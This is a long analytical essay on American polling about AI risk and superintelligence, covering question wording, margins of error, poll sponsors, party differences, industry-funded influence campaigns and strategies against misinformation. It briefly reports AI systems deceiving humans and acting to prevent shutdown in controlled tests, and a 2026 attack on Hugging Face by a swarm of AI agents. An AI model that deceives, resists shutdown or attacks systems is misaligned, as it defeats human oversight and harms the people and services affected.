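The share of Americans who say they want to stop AI development depends on the other options they are given. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. The *Politico* poll asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know. A year earlier, a survey for the Future of Life Institute found that 64% supported an "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe. That survey asked about each approach separately, so respondents could support slower development as well.

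The polls used different samples and wordings, so comparing them can't show exactly how much the answer options matter. But the pattern makes sense, because someone who mainly wants AI to go more slowly will pick "slow down" if it is available and "pause" if the only alternative is to carry on as before. CBS's finding that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it is compatible with all three polls.

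Fox News provides a closer comparison because the same two polling firms carried out both of its surveys, six weeks apart, with about 1,000 registered voters each. The December 2025 survey offered two choices. *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to manage the risks and 2 in 10 favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The January 2026 survey asked about the pace of AI use and offered three choices. *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that 6 in 10 voters said it was too fast, 3 in 10 said it was right and 6% said it was too slow. Some voters who favour a careful approach over rapid advancement probably think the current pace is right.

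*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, shows most clearly how support for a policy depends on the alternative offered. The institute asked about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, which 66% chose. The institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition, which seems right.

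In agree/disagree questions put to the same voters, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. This is similar in substance to the ban that 21% chose, although it covers only AI smarter than humans, and a voter could reasonably want to stop that while allowing systems a little better than today's. But the statement also mentions no drawbacks or competing proposal. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, and agreeing is easier when the statement sounds like common sense. The most popular item, at 86%, was a "guaranteed off switch" for the most powerful systems. Researchers still treat reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem, but the item specified no mechanism, so agreeing with it doesn't commit anyone to a particular law.

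Agree/disagree items can also point the other way. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans whether they agreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. In the same survey, 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given the potential benefits. A company could quote these results and a campaign for a ban could quote the 82%, and both would be accurate.

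A forced choice is usually the better guide to what voters would accept, because legislators also have to choose between proposals, but its value depends on the alternatives offered. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), which gave a reason for each option, 59% chose strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation. The AI Policy Institute found a larger majority, 78% to 8%, for mandatory standards over no regulation. Its standards came with safeguards against bioweapons and loss of control, while its "no regulation" option put all the responsibility for illegal activity on users, which few people would find attractive.

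### Definitions, labels and a cut-off at 61%

Most of these polls were about AI in general, but a poll for the Future of Life Institute focused on more advanced systems. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and showed them descriptions of two kinds of AI before asking what they thought.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces both descriptions. "Expert-level AI" performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which is close to AGI. "Superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best human performance "across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to superintelligence. Of the people who read these descriptions, 17% thought nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and 30% thought so for superhuman AI. Including those who would allow each kind only once it is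 proven safe and controllable, 57% opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions and 64% opposed developing superhuman AI.

This is useful evidence that people distinguish between expert-level and superhuman AI, and that a poll about "AI" in general doesn't measure opinion about superintelligence. But the descriptions differ in more than capability. Critics warn of "significant risks" in the description of expert-level AI and of "extreme risks" in the description of superhuman AI. The second description also mentions that many researchers expect a rapid transition from expert-level to superhuman AI, perhaps within weeks. The benefits also go from "many" to "enormous", so the text isn't one-sided. Still, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 17% to 30% comes from the label, how much from the capabilities and how much from the word "extreme". To find out, a pollster would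 have to vary them separately and assign people to versions at random.

The survey also asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely advanced AI is to cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. Bryson Gillette divided the scale into five bands (0–20, 21–40, 41–60, 61–80 and 81–100) and reported that half of Americans think such harm "very likely". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) uses the same answers to report that two-thirds of adults worry that harm is "likely (61% or greater chance)".

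Both figures can be correct. Half of the respondents seem to have been in the top band and about another sixth in the band below it, so counting one band gives a half and counting both gives two-thirds. The cut-off at 61 comes only from how the answers were banded. In ordinary English anything over 50% is more likely than not, but the institute's headline figure leaves out a person who answered 60. The institute printed its cut-off, but someone who repeats the headline will probably leave it out.

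The rest of the sentence matters more than the cut-off. "Without proper safeguards" builds part of the answer into the question, because a safeguard by definition prevents harm. An engineer who expects companies to install excellent safeguards could still answer 90. "Significant harm to humanity" also covers much more than extinction, including mass unemployment. The result therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of Americans expect a catastrophe, and a headline that dropped the condition would be misinformation even though the poll was sound.

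### Opinions formed during the interview

About half of the people in Bryson Gillette's survey had thought about AI's long-term effects on society often or very often, but a larger share were concerned about them. Respondents who knew least about what AI can do were less likely to have thought about those effects, but 70% of them were still concerned. Survey researchers use the term "pseudo-opinion" for an answer that people make up on the spot because they were asked.

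An opinion formed in this way still has some value. It may show how someone would react if the subject came up in an election, and jurors also form their views from what other people tell them. But the opinion depends heavily on the pollster's few sentences, since the respondent has little else to go on. The 64% who opposed superhuman AI under current conditions were reacting to a description of roughly 150 words, and many of them may never have thought about the question before or since.

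Jain's figures show how lightly people can hold such views. Of the voters polled, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters polled) didn't put AI among their two most important issues. Jain's headline says they "don't care". Other possible explanations are that they expect extinction in a distant century, think that no politician can prevent it, or picked "likely" without much thought. A single poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

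### What the margin of error covers

Pollsters publish a margin of error, which shows how far a result might be off because they interviewed a sample instead of everybody. For a simple random sample, where every voter has the same chance of being picked, the usual formula at the 95% confidence level is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of people in the sample and p is the share who gave a particular answer. The margin is largest when p is one half, so pollsters normally quote the margin for that case. For the AI Policy Institute's 1,007 voters, that margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,007), or about 3.1 percentage points.

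The institute reports 4.2 points instead. The likely reason is weighting. If a sample contains too few young men without degrees, for example, the pollster counts each of them more than once, and the result then depends heavily on a few people. The institute weighted its sample by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and vote in 2024, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Statisticians express the loss of precision as a design effect, which is the square of the ratio between the two margins:

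design effect = (4.2 / 3.09)² ≈ 1.85

Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives an effective sample size of about 545, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of that size.

This does not make it a worse poll than the others. AP-NORC's margin of 2.9 points for 2,140 adults implies almost the same design effect, about 1.87. Bryson Gillette also weighted its sample, but the margin it reports, 2.2 points for 2,000 adults, is exactly what the formula gives for a simple random sample. Its margin is smaller only because it leaves out the added error from weighting.

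The 4.2-point margin of error hardly matters for most of the institute's results, such as a majority of 78% to 8%. It matters more for close results, such as those on local data centres, which 47% would allow with AI guardrails and 38% would ban. The margin of error on the difference between two answers is larger than the margin on either one. Here it is close to eight points, so the nine-point lead only just exceeds it. When the alternative was data centres without AI rules, 57% chose the ban. The wording of the ban was identical both times, so changing the other option raised support for the ban by 19 points, far more than sampling error would explain.

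The formula also assumes random selection. AP-NORC and Ipsos come close to that with their panels, but the AI Policy Institute used online panels that people join voluntarily. Volunteers may differ from other people in ways that weighting by age and education can't correct, and they may well be more comfortable with technology. The institute answers that YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023. That is reassuring about those questions, but YouGov also relies on volunteers, so the comparison would not reveal a bias that both polls share.

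Results for subgroups, such as age groups, are even less certain. In the institute's June survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In ABC's October poll, the young were more negative, with 65% of adults under 30 saying AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In Fox News polls, voters under 30 were more likely than the oldest voters to want a slower pace in December, but less likely to say AI was moving too fast in January. The questions differ, and young people may well like using AI but dislike what it does to society. Anyone who claims that the young, or the old, are the most worried about AI is probably relying on a single poll.

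### Who pays for the poll

The AI Policy Institute calls its polling independent, but TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes it as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path". Like the Future of Life Institute, it wants the public to support regulation, and both can use polls showing such support when they talk to legislators. Companies have interests too. Google paid for "Our Life With AI", a survey of roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries that Ipsos (2026) carried out in autumn 2025. That title emphasizes everyday use, whereas the Future of Life Institute's survey gave respondents a list of reasons not to develop AI, including human extinction.

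Sponsors rarely need to falsify a poll's results, because they can shape them by choosing the question. The campaign group Demand Progress asked whether AI could become dangerous in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The question gives frightening examples of danger and no reason to answer no, and it asks only whether AI could become dangerous, not how likely that is.

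Sponsors and their allies also choose how to present the results. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a "careful controlled approach", which would keep tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) listed this result in a digest of polls, under a heading that Americans overwhelmingly reject competition with China as a reason for "Leaving AI Unregulated". The careful approach may imply some regulation, but the question wasn't about whether Congress should leave AI unregulated.

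Still, who paid for a poll is not enough reason to dismiss it. Fox News has no obvious interest in slowing AI down, and a Democratic and a Republican firm run its polls together. Its December question about China resembled the AI Policy Institute's, and it found a slightly larger majority for caution. The institute's first well-known result came from a 2023 YouGov poll about the pace of AI. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72% of voters wanted to slow it down and 8% to speed it up. AP-NORC got similar results in 2026, with 64% and 8%. When pollsters with different interests get similar answers, the finding is probably real. There is less to compare on superintelligence, because the most detailed survey comes from an organisation that wants to prohibit it for now.

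Nearly all of these polls are American. The Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey covered four European countries as well, but Seismic is also a campaigning organisation.

### Democrats and Republicans

In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. ABC and its partners found that 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and that 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The gap between the parties is clear, but slightly more than half of Republicans agree with most Democrats about pace and regulation.

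The AI Policy Institute concluded in June that partisan differences were "negligible". On the off switch, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed. The parties can't differ much on a statement that almost everyone agrees with. The survey also included only about 339 Republicans, so the margin of error on their 83% is around five points, and the five-point difference between the parties could easily be chance. The institute has shown that both parties like the idea of controllable AI, but they could still split over a bill on how to control it.

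Which party is more supportive can also depend on the subject. In the same survey, more Republicans than Democrats supported export controls on AI (72% to 61%) and national-security testing (65% to 56%). Campaigners will therefore find more support among Republicans if they describe regulation as protection against foreign adversaries than if they describe it as government-led safety standards.

The parties' positions don't look fixed either. Rutgers University found in late 2024 that 56% of Democrats, but only 45% of Republicans, had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Two years later Democrats were the warier party on most questions. By then President Trump had taken office, sided with faster development and called warnings about AI a "hoax". Voters often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust, which would explain the change. Democrats' dislike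 of the technology executives around the president would also explain it. In October, 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% trusted the Democrats more and 19% the Republicans.

That matters for correcting false beliefs because once a claim becomes a mark of party loyalty, people have a reason to reject a correction from the other party. The extinction figures suggest that views on superintelligence have not yet become such a mark, since 60% of Democrats did not call the risk high and a quarter of Republicans did.

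### Measuring false beliefs

Almost all the findings so far concern attitudes, such as worry and support for regulation, which can't be false in the way that Pinker's claim about missing AGI projects was. Someone who rates the risk of extinction "high" or "low" is taking a position on an open question. Polls can reveal false beliefs only if they include questions with known answers, and few do.

Asking people for their reasons can show whether an attitude rests on a false belief. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, did this after the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI in 2023. In its survey of American adults, 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then sorted the written explanations of those who disagreed. The most common reason, given by 36% of them,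 was that other problems were more important, often climate change. The next most common, at 23%, was that AI would not cause extinction, though some of these people still thought it posed other risks. About 9% said humans would keep AI under control.

None of these reasons is plainly a factual mistake. Whether climate change deserves more effort than AI is partly a value judgement, and whether AI could cause extinction is an open question. A campaigner who sent the dissenters corrections, assuming they were misinformed, would have misunderstood most of them. People's explanations of their own answers are not always reliable, and these date from 2023, when AI systems could do much less. But they are better evidence of why people reject a warning than the percentage who reject it is.

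Bryson Gillette's survey comes closest to a factual test. It asked whether AI can already do various things, or when it will be able to, and scored 16 answers. About 24% of adults had high knowledge, with at least 12 correct answers, 61% had moderate knowledge and 15% had low. Many people knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew that it can deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent people from shutting it down. Researchers had already observed both behaviors in controlled tests.

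A wrong answer here may show a lack of information rather than a false belief. "Not sure" was one of the options, and someone who has never heard of the shutdown experiments has not accepted misinformation about them. Some of the answers counted as correct are also debatable. One was that AI cannot experience genuine emotions, which Bryson Gillette treated as knowledge. Most researchers would accept this for present systems, but nobody has a test to settle it. The answer about running a successful company could go out of date within a few years.

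The score has a further problem as evidence for the Future of Life Institute's claim that informed people want tighter safeguards. Among high scorers, 67% thought significant harm very likely without safeguards, compared with 30% of low scorers. But some points went to people who said that AI can already deceive humans and resist shutdown, a belief that gives them an obvious reason to expect harm. Part of the relationship between knowledge and worry was therefore built into the test. The claim would be more convincing if the relationship held for the neutral items alone.

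The pattern is different when people rate their own knowledge. In the same survey, 46% of people who described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of people with low test scores. Those who rated themselves highly may be overestimating their knowledge, or they may know things about AI that the 16 items didn't measure. Either way, a poll that compares "people who know a lot about AI" with everyone else can produce opposite results depending on whether it tests people's knowledge or asks them to rate it.

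There is hardly any evidence on whether people know what AI companies are trying to build. Bryson Gillette told its respondents that several companies, including Meta and OpenAI, had said they intended to build superhuman AI. That made sense for a survey about support, but it meant the survey could not measure how many people had believed otherwise. CBS News (2026) asked in May what AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI for. 78% of respondents said replacing human workers, and the same share said giving themselves more power, compared with 71% for scientific and medical advances and 68% for making tasks easier. These answers are about motives, and someone could give all four without knowing that any company is working towards superintelligence.

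## Who gains from doubt and who gains from alarm

In a CBS News poll, 78% of Americans said AI companies want more power for themselves, which gives them a reason to distrust what those companies say about superintelligence. They might suspect a company of playing down the danger to avoid regulation, or of playing it up to make its product sound powerful. Both accusations were common by 2026, and people on each side of the debate use them to dismiss the other.

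### Baum's prediction

In a 2018 paper, Seth Baum raised the possibility that people could use scepticism about superintelligence for political ends. His institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, summarises the paper in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*. Baum separates intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which has some other aim, such as stopping a law. One statement can have both aims.

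His first premise is that industries have promoted doubt about science to resist regulation. When research in the 1950s linked smoking to cancer, tobacco companies promoted the idea that the science was unresolved and that governments therefore had no grounds to regulate. Other industries later did the same about acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals, with help from people who opposed regulation on principle. These campaigns were usually aimed at officials and the public rather than scientists. ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed the science of climate change while its publicity campaigns questioned it.

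The second premise is that AI companies may have profits to protect. Baum thought firms generally spread doubt only when regulation threatens their income. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and others had AGI projects in 2018, but nobody knew then how profitable they would be.

Third, superintelligence is unusually well suited to the strategy of promoting doubt. Many computer scientists already doubted it for their own reasons, partly because their field had lost funding when earlier grand predictions failed, so a company would not have to create the doubt itself. The doubt could also last, because nobody can run an experiment on a technology that does not exist. And many of the people who understand AI best work for the companies that would profit from it. Baum compares this to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.

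He concluded only that companies might politicise scepticism about superintelligence. He took no position on whether the sceptics were right, and he acknowledged that regulation could do more harm than good.

In his description of 2018, sceptics were not running advertising campaigns and rarely attacked the scholars who worried. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni apologised after publishing a quotation that compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. A few executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, had played down the danger, but *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* found "only hints" of corporate misinformation about AI. By this account, evidence for his prediction would have included paid campaigns, personal attacks without apology, and a gap between what a company's scientists believe and what its publicists say.

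Baum added that companies might instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, as polluters do when they advertise how green they are. His broad prediction is almost impossible to refute, because denial and concern both fit it. The narrower prediction that companies would pay to spread doubt about the danger is the one worth testing.

### What the industry's money bought

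Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced $125 million in donations to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes regulations it thinks would constrain AI innovation. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The donors were OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

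Most of what Leading the Future bought had nothing to do with doubt about superintelligence. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns by its network and a rival network, and found that the ads often don't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", President Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The network took this approach from the cryptocurrency industry, which had success in 2024 with ads about whatever voters already cared about. Viewers learn nothing about superintelligence from these ads, true or false, and a company that can help elect friendly legislators this way doesn't need to change what the public believes.

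Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of the network, does try to persuade the public. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group would advertise for federal rather than state regulation. It also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters after spending at least half a million dollars on ads to sign them up, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, citing a WIRED investigation, reported that the group paid influencers first to praise American AI and then to warn about China's. A warning about China gives people a reason to accept the risks of AI or stop thinking about them, but unlike the tobacco companies' message, it doesn't tell them that the risks are unproven.

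Two investigations found something closer to Baum's prediction. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported in November 2026 that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" taken money to promote pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of their posts disclosed no sponsor, though one named Build American AI. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* linked the super PAC to fake accounts that mocked its opponents. One account, "Doomers are dumb", switched from generic jokes to AI around the time Build American AI started campaigning. It began arguing with a supposed AI sceptic called "Jonathan Doomer", who had started posting about AI on the same day. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove who ran the accounts.

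### The "hoax" posts

President Trump was the most prominent doubter. On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, Trump posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" and everything else bad about it was "a HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also blamed a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he likened the warnings to those about climate change. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that he also compared them to the Russia investigation and his own impeachments.

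Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, wrote that Trump had recast the debate in "starkly personal terms". In one post, quoted in NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy*, Trump accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson gave reporters a milder interpretation, saying that people were predicting everyone's death within ten years and that the president only meant this would not happen.

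Baum expected industry and ideological opponents of regulation to reinforce each other, and there are signs of that here. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, agreed with Trump in a phone call that day that the alarm was excessive. David Sacks, a White House adviser, backed a group called Innovation Council Action. The group planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But nobody has shown that a company prompted the posts, and Trump was attacking the heads of leading AI companies.

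### Where the prediction failed

Baum's comparison with tobacco does not fit those companies. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for more government oversight in September 2026, and Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stricter rules. That was half of what the group had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The side that wanted more regulation spent more on the midterm elections. Public First says it spent over $63 million, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

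OpenAI's position is less clear than Anthropic's. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic also supports the more aggressive laws that New York and California have passed. Leading the Future also wants a single national approach. A mandatory national law could be stricter than any current law, or it could replace state laws with weaker ones, so OpenAI's call for one doesn't show that it wants strict rules.

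Unlike ExxonMobil, which publicly doubted a danger that its scientists acknowledged, OpenAI publicly acknowledges a danger while its president, Brockman, funds Leading the Future, a group that fights many of the proposed remedies. OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped to conceive the group, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI denies any corporate tie to the network and says it has given the network no money, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian summary of the WIRED investigation. Brockman may be having second thoughts, since he backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites *The New York Times*.

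Baum also expected politicised doubt to work very well if anyone tried it, but so far it hasn't worked that well. In NBC's exit poll at the midterms, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Leading the Future's most famous success was the Democratic primary defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. It spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone can't explain the result. Forty-one of the 48 candidates the network backed won seats in Congress, but many of those seats were safe.

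### Alarm as advertising

The opposite charge is that AI companies gain from alarm, because a company warning that its product might one day overpower humanity is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Some critics go further and think the warnings protect the companies from regulation that would really hurt them.

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that talk of extinction works mainly as an "ideological distraction" from the power that a few companies have gained over data and computing, and that a financial bubble amplifies it. He says regulators then spend their time on hypothetical systems, while the dominant firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and escape antitrust and privacy law. In his view, the public accepts present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. He draws on Shoshana Zuboff, who calls this last effect "epistemic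 extortion", and on Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who said in 2025 that science-fiction scenarios were diverting attention from the concentration of power. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* likewise argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work".

Campaigners have an interest too, because an organisation that raises money to prevent extinction would lose donors if people stopped believing in the danger. Campaigners can also be selective in what they say about their own backers. Transformer points out that Public First Action presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

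The history counts against the idea that companies invented the alarm. Newport, who is sceptical of the alarm, traces it in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* to thinkers such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were discussing rogue AI as a hypothetical problem well before ChatGPT. Companies can still exploit a fear they did not create, but many people inside them seem to mean what they say. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress in 2024 that outsiders often treat talk of AGI as a marketing ploy, while the companies' scientists and engineers pursue it as an entirely serious goal. Her testimony is evidence that they are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

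Whether alarm favours large firms depends on what the resulting rules require. Noema's essay criticises, among other measures, obligations for large models and for future systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Those obligations fall on the biggest developers and spare small ones. But a market leader can still gain from regulation. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, and smaller rivals complained that the law would lock in its lead.

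Trump unintentionally gave another reply by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right about the cost, the executives have no financial reason to invent the danger, which weakens his claim that it is a hoax. Critics such as El Louadi would answer that the companies expect much gentler rules.

El Louadi's own evidence is also out of date. He wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed "autonomous strategic awareness" in an AI system. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents were far from superintelligent, and the attack doesn't show that AI can improve itself without limit, which he also disputes. But it does give people who don't profit from alarm a reason to worry.

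Better evidence could settle much of this. A company that issues warnings only for publicity would oppose any rule that costs it money, while one that believes them would sometimes delay a profitable product or support rules that hurt it more than its rivals. Anthropic's support for state laws is some evidence that it believes its warnings, but the evidence is weaker because nobody knows how much those laws cost Anthropic compared with its competitors. Internal messages would be better evidence, because messages that showed executives laughing at the danger would prove the critics right. Campaigners can be judged by whether they publicise findings that make the danger look smaller.

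### What a motive can show

Even proof that someone has a motive for making a claim would not show that the claim is false. Scientists know from studies of smokers that smoking causes cancer, and they would know it even if nobody made money from cigarettes. Some people profit from claiming that superintelligence would be dangerous, and others profit from denying it. If a motive made a claim false, both the claim and its denial would be false, which is impossible.

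A motive does change how much a statement counts as evidence. Probability theory gives a simple rule for this:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before × P(warning if danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the odds of serious danger at 1 to 4 and then hears a company warn about it. If the company had an 80% chance of issuing the warning whether or not the danger was real, the odds stay at 1 to 4. If the chance was 80% with real danger but only 20% without it, the warning is four times as likely when the danger is real, and the odds rise to 1 to 1. A strong enough motive to warn can therefore make a warning useless as evidence, but it can't make it evidence of safety unless the company would be more likely to warn when there was no danger. The same applies to reassurance from a company that would offer it either way.

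People who distrust the speakers therefore still have to look at the arguments. For example, Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, tells people not to trust "self-interested billionaires" but to take the danger of their technology seriously.

### Disagreement or deceit

Disinformation requires both a false claim and an intention to deceive. Trump's post forecasts that AI will not destroy humanity, which is still an open question, as is Johnson's narrower claim about the next ten years. By using the word "hoax", Trump also accuses somebody of making the danger up. That accusation is false as an account of the warnings in general, because Bostrom's book came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and plenty of people who warn about superintelligence plainly believe what they say. But calling the post disinformation would require evidence that Trump knew the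 accusation was false, such as a private remark contradicting the post, and nobody has produced any. His signature on the White House accord two weeks later isn't enough, because a politician can sign a voluntary agreement about a risk he thinks people exaggerate.

Amodei's essay contains a forecast too. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". This claim is also open, and it is hard to disprove because a year without a takeover would not show that no swarm was capable of one. Amodei has an interest in the matter, since he runs a competitor of the company whose agents carried out the attack. Anthropic's spending on regulation suggests that he means what he says, though skeptics may see it as a plan to burden rivals. A reader who finds the forecast exaggerated can ask what measurements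 it rests on, but unless there is evidence that Amodei doesn't believe it himself, this is a disagreement with him and not grounds for calling him dishonest.

The paid influencers are a clearer case of deceit, even where what they said was true. According to The Insider, marketing agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video, and the suggested script had the speaker say she had just found out that China was trying hard to overtake America in AI. That claim about China is true, so a fact-checker who looked only at it would find nothing to correct. But viewers would think the speaker was sharing her own discovery, when a political group had paid for the video.

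## Stopping false claims before they spread

People who watched the sponsored TikTok videos about China could find out later who had paid for them, but by then they had already absorbed the message. This is why Seth Baum prefers preventing false claims to correcting them. His paper *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* describes experiments in which psychologists told people a story, such as one about volatile chemicals starting a fire, and then told them there had been no such chemicals. People accepted the correction when asked about it directly, but they still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story.

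Baum admits that his ideas about prevention are more speculative than those about correction, because researchers had paid prevention little attention. Psychologists can study correction in a laboratory by giving people a false claim and then retracting it, but prevention depends on what journalists, politicians and companies do, which varies from case to case. He still proposes five strategies: educating prominent speakers, damaging the reputations of people who spread false claims, putting pressure on companies, steering journalists towards open questions, and imposing legal duties.

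### Teaching the people the public listens to

Baum suggests educating the scholars, celebrities and journalists who talk about superintelligence, because they pass on their mistakes to large audiences. But they are busy, and those who already repeat a false claim are as hard to correct as anyone else. Baum thinks it may be more productive to approach people who haven't made up their minds.

His model is the effort to teach climate science to television weather forecasters, who are many people's main source of environmental science. *Improving public understanding of climate change by supporting weathercasters* (Maibach, Cullen and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a 2010 survey of American forecasters, only 54% thought global warming was happening, 25% thought it wasn't and 21% were unsure. Nearly all were still interested in telling viewers about its local effects, but many said they lacked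 the time, suitable graphics or information they trusted.

The Climate Matters programme supplied all of these. It began in 2010 at one station in Columbia, South Carolina, where the chief meteorologist broadcast 13 short reports over a year about climate change in the city. The organisers then recruited forecasters respected by their colleagues, ran workshops, and sent out weekly packages of ready-made graphics. They also held mediation sessions, because forecasters were quarrelling about climate change. *Impact of the Climate Matters Program on Public Understanding of Climate Change* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2020) reports that forecasters broadcast 69 stories about climate change in 2014 and 3,535 in 2019. The programme now supplies more than 1,100 forecasters, according to *Climate Matters* (George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication).

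The programme's effect on forecasters' beliefs is less clear. In 2010, 31% were convinced that humans were the main cause of global warming, and by 2017 about 80% attributed it to humans. Maibach and his co-authors wrote in 2022 that their approach increased forecasters' knowledge. But in the 2020 paper, Myers and colleagues, including Maibach, wrote that the shift in forecasters' views is not enough to infer that the programme caused it.

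Informing a speaker does not guarantee that the audience will learn more. In *Localized Climate Reporting by TV Weathercasters Enhances Public Understanding of Climate Change*, Feygina, Myers and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 1,200 viewers in Chicago and Miami to watch a forecaster from their own city give either three climate reports or three ordinary weather reports, each one or two minutes long. On an 11-point scale, those who watched the climate reports were 0.33 points more certain that climate change was happening and 0.23 points more inclined to blame human activities. Conservatives and liberals responded about equally. Viewers' sense that they understood how climate change works rose more, by 0.58 points, so some may have gained more confidence than knowledge. Viewers answered straight after watching, and several of the researchers worked for organisations that run the climate-reporting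 programme.

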